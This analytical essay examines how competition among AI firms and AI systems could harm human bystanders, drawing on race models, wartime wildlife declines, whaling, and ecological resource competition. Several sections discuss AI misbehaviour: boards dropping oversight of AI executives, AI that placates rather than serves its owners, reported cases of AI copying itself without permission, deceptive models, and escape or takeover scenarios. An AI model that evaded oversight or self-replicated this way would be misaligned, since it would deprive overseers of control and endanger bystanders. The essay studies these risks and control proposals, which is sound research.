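The heads of two AI companies have described a similar bind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also liked the idea but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that improve a technology until they choose to stop. Each firm profits from being ahead, but every advance risks a disaster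 that would end both firms' profits.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, usually later than a firm without rivals would have stopped. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may go on forever, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. Both will also race until there is a disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

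*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that slowed all three equally would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

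In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

In both models, disaster destroys the racers' own profits, so they have a reason to want an agreement. Rivals have less reason to want one when the damage falls only on others. Two AI-run companies could trust and observe each other perfectly and still drain a river that only people drink from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in today's industry, where companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, come late or are hard to trace.

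There is also some experimental evidence that competition encourages risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind in a simplified race. However, that finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the players' choices endangered only themselves.

### War and wildlife

Human conflicts show how rivalry can harm bystanders in the real world. *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022) reviews the evidence, including the pair's 2018 study of 36 species of large plant-eating mammals in 126 African protected areas between 1946 and 2010. Populations were stable in peacetime, but one year of conflict every two to five decades was enough to make them decline, and they almost always shrank where conflict was frequent. Conflict frequency predicted these trends better than any other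 factor in the study, including drought and the size of the protected area.

The number of people killed made no detectable difference. This suggests that the animals suffered less from the fighting itself than from its side effects. Hungry people hunt for food, automatic weapons make hunting easier, and rangers can no longer enforce the law. Armed groups also have a direct reason to kill wildlife, because they can trade ivory for the guns they need to match their enemies. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* lists the trade of animal products for weapons among the causes of wartime declines. Beyers, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory*, found that the number of elephants in a Congolese forest reserve fell by nearly half around the time of the 1995–2006 civil war.

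During Mozambique's civil war, hunters were after the large plant-eaters in Gorongosa National Park, which lost more than 90 per cent of them. Several of the top predators also disappeared from the park, although they were bystanders. Hunters rarely eat predators, but the predators lost their prey and died in snares meant for other animals.

War also seems to speed up the loss of forests. Daskin and Pringle cite a study of the tropics between 1992 and 2015, in which forest loss was two to four times as fast in conflict areas as in peaceful ones. The study did not control for population density or how easily people could reach the forest, so some of the difference may have other causes. Wars also combine rivalry with the collapse of government, so it is hard to tell from any of this evidence how much damage each does. Fishing and whaling allow a cleaner comparison, because the rivals competed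 under rules that governments later changed.

### Races for fish and whales

Until the mid-1990s, the halibut fishery off Alaska had a limit on the total catch but not on each boat's catch. Whoever fished fastest got the most, as in the contest model. Owners bought more gear, more boats joined, and the fleet reached the limit sooner each year. By the early 1990s, the season in the main fishing areas had shrunk to two or three openings of about a day each. Crews went out in dangerous weather and abandoned lines they had no time to haul in. The hooks on those lines kept killing fish, which went to waste.

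In 1995 regulators gave each eligible owner a fixed share of the catch. Nobody could gain by hurrying any more, and the season lengthened to about eight months. In 2017 Anna Birkenbach and two colleagues compared 39 American fisheries that adopted this remedy, known as catch shares, with similar ones that did not, and found strong evidence that it lengthened seasons. Catch shares work only if an authority can keep out boats that have no share, and they favour those who were already fishing when regulators handed the shares out.

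Whaling nations had a similar race in the Antarctic. From 1946 they shared a yearly quota of 16,000 "blue whale units" (one unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales). The season closed when the fleets together reached the quota, so each nation built faster and more powerful boats. By the mid-1950s, the season lasted only about two months. In 1962 the nations agreed to divide the quota among themselves, which removed the reason to race.

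The whales kept declining, however, because the total catch allowed was still far higher than they could withstand. The Soviet Union also concealed catches of roughly 180,000 whales worldwide over three decades. International observers began to sail with the fleets only in 1972, and the general ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s. Dividing a prize can therefore stop the waste of a race, but saving what the rivals are using up also requires a low enough total and some way to detect cheating.

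### The production web

The production web story in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with technology companies selling rival programs that can do a manager's job. Businesses that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with each other because they can strike deals and deliver faster than companies run by people. Together with new robot factories, they form the production web. They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell the public plenty of cheap goods.

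Human oversight fails gradually. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail they need for an audit. Harm is hard to prove in court because consumers are doing so well. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time people agree that the companies threaten their survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The companies then use up or ruin what people need and machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

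Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. For example, if something distracts one person in a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It makes little difference who is in front, and it may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, if one company in the production web shut down, others would take over its business. Critch therefore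 wants to reduce the competitive pressure, as well as build AI systems that care whether humans survive.

The contest model supports part of this argument, since one rival's restraint removed only a third of the damage. But the stories end the same way because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate a robust process without showing that one exists. They also depend on competition staying fierce for years. In reality, inefficient companies often survive for a long time, especially if they have few competitors or government support.

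### Would companies that obey their owners do the same damage?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the story in the online discussion of Critch's essay. He argued that a company run by aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its owners want, could automate, trade and reinvest as fast as any other and still hand its wealth to its shareholders when they asked for it. Competition makes companies produce and save, but it doesn't determine what they eventually spend the proceeds on. If food or clean air ran short, the shareholders would want some, and their AI would try to get it. On this view, the people in the story die because the AI systems are misaligned, which would be just as dangerous with only one AI.

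Christiano also expected the share of the world's wealth held by owners who spend some of their income on human needs to shrink very slowly. If one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their income while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent, Christiano estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, the owner ends up thousands of times richer than before.

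Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition reduces it. For example, a company's board at first meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match those wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept up their checks, but they fail to agree on this. Small flaws can also matter over enough decisions. A system that gets each decision right 99.99 per cent of the time has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row.

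Christiano considered an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants a clear case of misalignment. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that a few governments control much of the world economy and could force companies to slow down. He thought that with honest AI advisers, their leaders would learn that the race was about to kill them, and would be few enough to make a deal. Critch was less hopeful. His personal judgement, which was not based on a calculation, was that such a race has at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

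Christiano is right that competition by itself doesn't turn a company against its owners. If alignment holds up, the production web is a much less convincing account of how everyone, including shareholders, could die. But this argument gives much less reason to think that bystanders are safe. In the contest model, every rival serves its own interests perfectly, and bystanders still suffer. A mine run by a perfectly obedient AI can poison a river that its shareholders never drink from, and people who own nothing may have no AI working for them.

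Solving Christiano's problem would still make Critch's easier, because aligned AI systems could warn their owners and help them negotiate. But the owners and their governments would have to reach an agreement while they still had enough control to enforce it. The whaling nations reached an agreement only after killing most of the largest whales. People whose drinking water was running out could not wait as long as those nations, some of which had other industries to turn to.

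### When rivalry protects bystanders

Rivalry can protect bystanders by keeping the rivals off land where the bystanders can live. The best-known example is the Korean Demilitarized Zone, where rare cranes and Asiatic black bears live between two armies. During Zimbabwe's war in the 1970s, elephants multiplied, reportedly because the bush was too dangerous even for ivory poachers. *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa* notes that land mines can create refuges for wildlife by keeping settlers and hunters away, but it also describes how wars deplete game. In Colombia, armed groups made people leave up to 30 per cent of the forest standing, partly for the groups' own cover. After the peace agreement, fires in the protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600 per cent.

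Rivalry between AI systems would protect people in this way only if the rivals valued an empty border more than the land's resources, and if enough people could live there. Even then, peace could remove the protection, as it did in Colombia. AI systems at peace might also keep expanding. In Critch's fastest story, three networks of self-copying factories avoid a war by dividing the Earth, and each then fills its sector as quickly as it can to prepare for a future war.

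Bystanders may also gain if a conflict uses up resources that the rivals would otherwise have put into expansion. An economic downturn during El Salvador's civil war reportedly slowed the clearing of forest for farms. Bystanders benefit only if the conflict does less damage than the growth it replaces. Two AI systems that used their resources to hack each other might take over less farmland than two that grew in peace, but only if they didn't build new data centres and power plants for the hacking.

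Rivalry is most useful to humans when they decide who wins. Companies that compete for customers have to offer something customers want, and parties that compete for votes have to please some of the voters. Corchón separates contests that produce something useful, such as research, from fights over monopoly rights. A government that cared about public welfare would often subsidise the useful contests and stop the fights over monopoly rights. Critch accepts that some robust processes protect society, and supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI. All of this requires that people still have money, votes or work that the rivals want.

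## Whether competition selects AI systems that ignore human needs

The contest model assumes a fixed set of rivals and calculates how hard each one competes. Over many rounds, competition can also change which systems are competing. If systems that ignore harm to humans earn more, and people therefore make more copies of them, they will become more common even if nobody wants that. Biologists call this selection, the process by which variants that last and multiply come to make up more of a population. Selection would make the argument that competition among AI systems could harm humans much stronger, because a developer who built a system that takes human needs into account could not assume that it would be the one to spread.

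### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from each other.
2. Inheritance: offspring or copies resemble whatever they came from.
3. Differences in survival or copying: some variants last longer or multiply faster than others.

Lewontin's 1970 version of the conditions referred to bodies and behaviour. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*, he later restated them more abstractly. They can apply to languages, products or software as well as to animals.

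The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, describes how the average of a trait z changes from one round of copying to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and zero if all systems are alike or the trait does not affect copying. Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its copies, and E is the average. If every copy is exact, Δz is zero and only selection changes the population. But engineers may retrain the copies, and their changes can outweigh selection.

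AI systems in 2026 meet all three conditions for evolution, at least minimally. They vary, because several companies train competing models and users adapt them to their own needs. They inherit traits, because anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can copy them exactly, and developers reuse code and data even when they train a model from scratch. Some models get much more use than others, and rivals imitate the successful ones. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks also concludes that modern AI already meets the conditions. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes a newer form of inheritance. In a system called Continual Harness, an AI agent refines its own instructions, skills and memory while it works, and keeps the changes.

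However, harmless processes can also meet Lewontin's conditions, such as a bakery dropping its worst-selling loaf each year. Boudry and Friederich describe a range from typical to marginal cases of natural selection. In a typical case, animals inherit their traits from one or two parents and change in small steps that nobody plans. By contrast, AI developers borrow ideas from each other, sometimes replace whole designs, and have some understanding of what a change will do. So meeting the three conditions shows that selection can occur in AI, but not which traits it will favour.

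### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

The argument starts with competition pushing companies to hand decisions to AI systems and to check the results less, as in Critch's production web. Companies also set different limits on their systems. For example, one company might forbid its factory's AI to break the law, while a rival lets its AI do so whenever the profit exceeds the expected fine. If dumping waste in a river is cheap and fines are low, the rival earns more and other companies adopt its system, even if none of them wants to harm the people downstream.

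Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others, even if the system has no selfish motives. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the genes behind this behaviour spread whatever the lion feels. Under this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish. This makes it easier to support the conclusion that competition selects for selfish AI, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming, since combine harvesters also put farmhands out of work.

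Selection could change AI systems quickly, which makes the argument more worrying. The speed of selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. Selection can also favour cooperation, but mostly between relatives or partners who can repay each other. AI systems are not related to humans, and they would have little reason to cooperate with people who had nothing to offer in return.

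As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could inspect and explain Deep Blue's rules. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was stronger and more versatile but harder to understand, and language models developed abilities that their makers had not expected. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weak evidence that competition favours systems that ignore human needs, because Deep Blue took no account of human needs either.

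### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, but people have let gentle, obedient dogs reproduce and have killed or isolated dogs that attacked people, so most breeds are gentle and obedient. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself.

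They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broader sense, defined by Lewontin's conditions, includes both breeding and blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing. The narrower sense includes only blind selection, which is where the reasons to expect selfishness come from. Markets are harder to classify because customers choose products deliberately, but their combined choices can produce a result that none of them intended.

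Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could select AI systems for lethality, much as people have bred some dogs for fighting. Breeders also select for their own needs, which can harm bystanders. Cattle are thoroughly domesticated, yet ranchers have cleared a great deal of forest for them and destroyed the habitat of many wild species. Docile cattle take up as much pasture as wild ones would. Similarly, companies could select AI systems that serve their customers perfectly and take no account of anyone else. The domestication argument is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will turn on their owners, but it gives little reason to think that people whom the owners overlook will be safe.

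A simple calculation gives an idea of how much human selection it takes to cancel a competitive advantage. Assume that in each round a careful AI system leaves 1 copy and a careless one leaves 1.1, and that 1 per cent of systems are careless at the start. If nobody intervenes, 54 per cent are careless after 50 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 100. But if developers find and withdraw one in ten of the careless copies each round, each careless system leaves only 0.99 copies on average, and the careless systems slowly die out. In general, if a careless system leaves w copies for every copy of a careful one, developers must remove more than this share of them:

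1 − 1/w

To keep careless systems from gaining ground on careful ones, developers must remove 9 per cent of them if they spread a tenth faster, 50 per cent if they spread twice as fast and 90 per cent if they spread ten times as fast. Checks that catch a small share are therefore enough when the advantage is small, provided they work equally well on every kind of careless system. If one kind is harder to detect, it will spread while developers remove the others.

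### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry extended the argument in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They count AI as evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment and favors whatever spreads well.

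They consider breeding the safer of these but doubt that it will stay safe. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, which made neither harder to control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because humans have more of it. A lack of intelligence does not guarantee safety either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

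Part of the evidence offered for the ecosystem scenarios comes from experiments with digital organisms, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. More than thirty years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray set no goal for them. Parasites soon evolved that skipped resource-intensive steps in copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Hosts evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved that exploited the old ones. Cooperative programs also appeared, but programs that exploited their cooperation spread among them.

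In AVIDA, a later platform, each program had its own protected memory and earned rewards for solving logic problems. Conflict and growing complexity evolved there too, as contests between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex abilities. Both experiments show that selection can produce exploitation without intent or much intelligence. However, their designers built the programs to copy themselves, an ability that Boudry and Friederich say AI systems outside the laboratory lack. The parasites also depended on the programs they exploited, whereas the threat to humans as bystanders comes from systems that don't need humans.

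AI could evolve much faster than living things. Animals mostly have to wait for random mutations, but an AI system could pass on what it had learned, or find useful code in a public library. Open Forum compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria.

The claim that self-replicating AI will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival assumes that its use of resources keeps growing. If such systems used a millionth of the world's electricity and their use doubled every year, they would use 13 per cent of today's supply after seventeen years and all of it after twenty. In practice something would stop the doubling, as it does for every growing population. The systems might run out of chips, which humans make, or people might switch them off. The claim is therefore convincing only if nothing else stops the growth before humans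 run short. How short they would run depends on the lowest level of the resource at which the population of AI systems could maintain itself, which ecologists call R*.

### How close is the danger?

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary and makes the same argument at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026). One dispute concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to rewrite it and tests the new version. Müller and his co-authors think such methods bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents leave descendants, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. Boudry is right about this example, since an agent that was good at spreading but bad at coding would leave few if any descendants.

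Models that anyone can download are a harder case. Boudry quotes the PNAS paper's argument that even if a company selects for docility, later users may select for something else. Social media platforms may want AI that holds people's attention, and attackers may want AI that helps them do damage. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes and produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind. But breeders with different purposes may still share some preferences. A hospital, a bank and an army want different things from AI, yet each may choose the system that gets more done, even if it uses more electricity and water.

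Boudry also doubts that selecting for ability makes AI harder to control, since chess programs have improved for decades without becoming less obedient. AI companies also retrain models that behave deceptively, and newer models do better on tests of alignment. The chess example is only partly reassuring, because a chess program cannot act outside the game. The behaviour of agents that can write software, spend money and manage other agents would be better evidence.

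In July 2026 Müller and colleagues replied that breeding can fail because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For instance, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. They also cited studies in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions or without permission. The April paper had described known agents as incapable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News. Müller and colleagues think such copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible, though they don't attribute the copying itself to evolution.

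These findings remove one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario. For uncontrolled selection to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways they pass on and keep finding computers to run on for many generations. Müller and colleagues argue for early regulation as a precaution, not because this has been proven.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry also warns that precaution can do harm, since opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more fossil fuel, and the pollution killed tens of thousands. In Boudry's view, today's AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. That may be true, but people can supply the drive. Scientific American predicts that the first threats will come from combinations of people and AI, such as a company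 with machine-run operations and a human owner who wants to dominate.

Boudry thinks humanity would probably survive even if some AI systems escaped human control. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite usually needs its host. Rats that reached islands on ships could kill the last birds without starving, because they could eat other things. AI systems that competed with humans for electricity but no longer needed them would be more like the rats. Boudry recognises that human hunters were an exception among predators because they exterminated large animals, but argues that escaped AI would face defenders that had AI of their own. That defence depends on the obedient systems remaining at least as capable as the escaped ones.

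### Where the two sides agree

Boudry and the three authors of the PNAS paper agree on more than their exchange might suggest:

- Natural selection can act on software, and AI could become dangerous this way before it matches human intelligence.
- Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not by itself make AI selfish. It matters who controls reproduction and what they select for.
- If AI systems evolved without human control, the threat would be grave.
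- An incomplete attempt to wipe out escaped systems would favour those that are hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.
- Nobody should release self-replicating AI agents.

Their main disagreement is about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry accepts that some systems will probably escape eventually, by accident or because someone releases them, but doesn't expect this to end the world. Neither side has estimated how long uncontrolled evolution would take to develop, which is a better reason for caution than for confidence in either view.

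### Keeping AI reproduction under human control

The authors want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The Brighter Side of News reports that their proposals include requiring human approval for any attempt by an AI system to deploy or host itself. Developers would also track where modifications to models came from, and routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. Licences, audits and staged releases would support these rules.

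Rana and Singh support this approach but think regulators need a way to recognise when a system is capable of evolving. They propose to check five properties:

1. whether it can copy itself or start new instances without human help
2. whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist
3. whether it has ways to produce new variants
4. whether rewards, sales, user attention or other pressures favour some variants over others
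5. whether it has access to the outside world, for example through cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, which makes the test easy to justify. Developers of powerful agents would also keep records of each system's ancestry, and regulators would forbid agents to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules would be easiest to apply to companies that run their own models and much harder to apply to models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall every copy.

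Complete control of copying is probably impossible, but partial control could still help. In the calculation above, developers could stop a small advantage from spreading by removing one careless copy in ten. The rules would also slow copying, which would give people more time to respond. They would do less for bystanders, because an authority could approve every copy of an AI system and still ignore the people living beside the system's power plants.

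### Two AI-run states

Limits on copying would not stop an organisation from growing. In the Scientific American thought experiment, the state that spends less on its people outgrows its generous neighbour without copying itself. Boudry and Friederich list the growth of empires and societies as a marginal case of natural selection because it involves no clearly defined reproduction. With only two states, luck could also decide the outcome, so the thought experiment is better understood as an argument about growth than about natural selection.

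The article states one condition under which competition would favor states that ignore human needs, which is that humans no longer make significant economic contributions. As long as people work, a state that spends money on schools and hospitals gets some of it back, so the less generous state could easily be the poorer one. The article therefore advises humans to stay economically relevant.

Another premise is that the cost of looking after people rises with the economy. Suppose both states start equal and earn a 10 per cent return on whatever they don't spend on people. If the generous state spends 30 per cent of its income on its people each year and the other spends 5 per cent, they grow by 7 and 9.5 per cent a year. The less generous state is about three times as rich after fifty years and ten times as rich after a hundred. But if each state spends a fixed amount, equal to 30 or 5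 per cent of its starting income, the less generous one never gets more than about 36 per cent ahead, because the spending becomes a trivial share of income as both economies grow. How far the less generous state pulls ahead therefore depends largely on whether people's needs are limited.

The less generous state must also be able to use its wealth to conquer the other. Stronger countries don't always conquer weaker ones. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and its stronger neighbours have not taken it over, partly because alliances and larger powers protect it. Two AI-run states might have no such protectors. Even without conquest, the generous state might cut its spending on people to keep up.

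Finally, the less generous state must keep its people poor or deprive them of something they need. If it kept giving them 5 per cent of its income, they would receive more than the other state's people after about 78 years, assuming equal populations. Scientific American suggests that the state might eventually dispense with its humans, but that doesn't follow from faster growth alone. Its people would be in more danger if they depended on something that growth could not increase, such as land, and the state had a more profitable use for it.

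## Competing demand for energy, land and water

AI systems can compete with people for land and water, even though they run on chips and electricity rather than food. The same field can grow wheat or hold solar panels, and the same river can supply a town or cool a data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI and other online services. In an ecological model of this kind of competition, one population pushes out another just by using what both need.

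### Tilman's model

In *Resources* (Tilman, 1980), the ecologist David Tilman set out a theory of species that affect each other only through the resources they use. They don't fight, poison or eat each other. Each population grows faster when more of the resource is available, up to some maximum. For microbes, the growth rate usually follows this curve:

growth rate = rR/(R + K)

Here R is the amount of the resource available and r is the fastest rate at which the population can grow. K is the resource level at which it grows at half that rate, so a population with a small K does well on very little. The population also loses a fraction m of its members each year. It holds steady when growth equals loss, which happens at the resource level R*:

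rR*/(R* + K) = m

Solving for R* gives

R* = Km/(r − m)

Couso, Soler-Bistué and colleagues (2023), in *Ecology theory disentangles microbial dichotomies*, derive the same formula for bacteria. A population grows and uses up more of the resource when the resource level is above the population's R*, and shrinks when the level is below it. If several populations live on one resource, the one with the lowest R* keeps growing after the others have begun to decline, and stops only when the resource has fallen to its own R*.

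Suppose that humans and two AI lineages, A and B, all depend on one resource, and that r is 0.5 and m is 0.1 for all three. R* is then a quarter of K. If K is 40 for humans, 24 for lineage A and 16 for lineage B, their R* values are 10, 6 and 4. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model works. Each population would change at the following yearly rates:

| Resource level | Humans | Lineage A | Lineage B |
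|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +4.7% | +9.2% |
| 6 | −3.5% | 0 | +3.6% |
| 4 | −5.5% | −2.9% | 0 |

With only humans present, the resource settles at 10. Once both lineages arrive, it falls to 4, and at that level the human population halves about every thirteen years. Neither lineage acts on humans directly, and lineage A dies out too. Lineage A alone could have displaced humans, because it draws the resource down to 6. But even if lineage A held back to leave humans enough, lineage B would still draw the resource down to 4.

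If the AI lineages' hardware wore out twice as fast (m = 0.2), their R* values would rise to 16 and 10.7, and humans would outlast both lineages. The model therefore doesn't predict that AI would win. Nobody can measure an R* for today's AI systems, because they cannot maintain themselves without people.

### How well the model fits real species

Experiments with simple organisms support the model well. When biologists grew two freshwater algae with little silicate, the species that needed less silicate could invade a culture of the other, but the other could not invade its culture. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, one review found that about 75 per cent of tests agreed with Tilman's theory. Of 25 studies of phytoplankton, the tiny algae that drift in water, 23 strongly supported it.

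There is less evidence for animals, partly because their populations take so long to stabilize. *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index* (Murrell and Juliano, 2012) avoided this problem by raising three mosquito species on different amounts of food and estimating R* from how well each group did. The estimates correctly predicted which species competed best.

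In nature, however, many species often live together on a few scarce resources, contrary to the simple model's prediction. *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms* (Siegel, Baker and colleagues, 2020) suggests that natural communities often never reach a steady state, and that grazing, temperature and other factors also affect which species survive. In the paper's experiment, which of two algae competed better depended on the temperature. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) shows mathematically that regular changes in conditions can let species coexist.

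Tilman also found that two species can coexist on two resources if each uses relatively more of the resource that most limits its own growth. This offers some hope for humans and AI systems, since people are mostly limited by food and machines by electricity. There is less hope if both resources come from the same land, because producing more electricity could then reduce the food supply.

### What the model leaves out

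The model of algae competing for silicate in a lake leaves out property rights and prices. People own farms and hold rights to water, and a family with a secure title to its field does not lose it just because someone else could live on less. When something becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, but a rich human can go on buying food however efficient the machines are. Humans could also trade with AI systems, for example by renting them land and buying food with the rent.

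The single-resource version leaves out substitution. Tilman distinguished essential resources, which a species cannot do without, from substitutable ones. Drinking water is essential for people, but a power company can replace gas with wind, and a data centre can cool its chips with air instead of water, though this uses more electricity.

Finally, the resource in the model renews itself in a fixed way, and nobody builds new supply. By contrast, IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* forecasts that the world's renewable power plants will add about 1,000 terawatt-hours (one trillion kilowatt-hours) of yearly output each year until 2030. But new supply would not be enough to save the losing population in the model, because if supply doubled, lineage B would multiply until the resource was back down to 4. Extra supply protects people only if it grows faster than the machines can multiply, or if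 people control some of it.

### How people could be priced out

In a market, price largely plays the role that the resource level plays in Tilman's model. Mohseni's point that AI could outbid humans depends on how much necessities cost relative to what people earn. Suppose a family spends 20 per cent of its income on food and water. If machine buyers push up the price by 8 per cent a year and the family's income grows by 2 per cent, these necessities will cost its entire income after about 28 years. A family that starts by spending half its income on them, as many poor families do, reaches that point after about 12 years.

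Rising incomes would not be enough to protect people if AI systems' incomes rose much faster. Suppose the humans and AI systems in the earlier income example spend the same share of their income on a fixed supply of land. The price of land then rises almost fourteenfold in thirty years, far faster than human income, and humans' share of the land shrinks along with their share of income.

That calculation leaves out the money landowners would make. They gain when the price of land rises, so tenants, city dwellers and people who have lost their wages would be in the most danger. An owner who leases a field to a solar company makes a sensible decision, but the people who then pay more for bread may live on another continent.

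Competition among human buyers has contributed to hunger of this kind before. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, was not mainly caused by a food shortage. According to official figures, the rice supply was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 per cent above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and rural labourers' wages had not kept up. Other scholars think the shortage was bigger than the official figures showed, but even if they are right, the labourers went hungry first because other buyers could pay more.

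### A story about farmland

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended death, something similar happens to nearly everyone. Language models handle much of the world's business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common a year later. Robots are patient and keep secrets, so people befriend them, and many come to believe robots deserve moral rights. More and more governments grant those rights. AI systems that used to advise politicians begin to run for office.

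In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, with a promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their makers. They soon do almost all paid work. Humans become a minority of consumers and of voters, and stock markets rise or fall with industries in which robots serve other robots.

People lose the land only after this. In one region after another, farming earns less than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short and few people can afford it. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines builds up in some places. People protest, but they have no money or political power. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

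Farming could disappear worldwide only after most people had lost their income, because if they still had money, hungry people would bid up the price of food until farming was profitable again. They would also have to lose their land, since a family that owned a field could refuse a solar company's offer and grow its own food. A government that answered to robot voters could tax such families off their land or force them to sell, but the story does not include this step.

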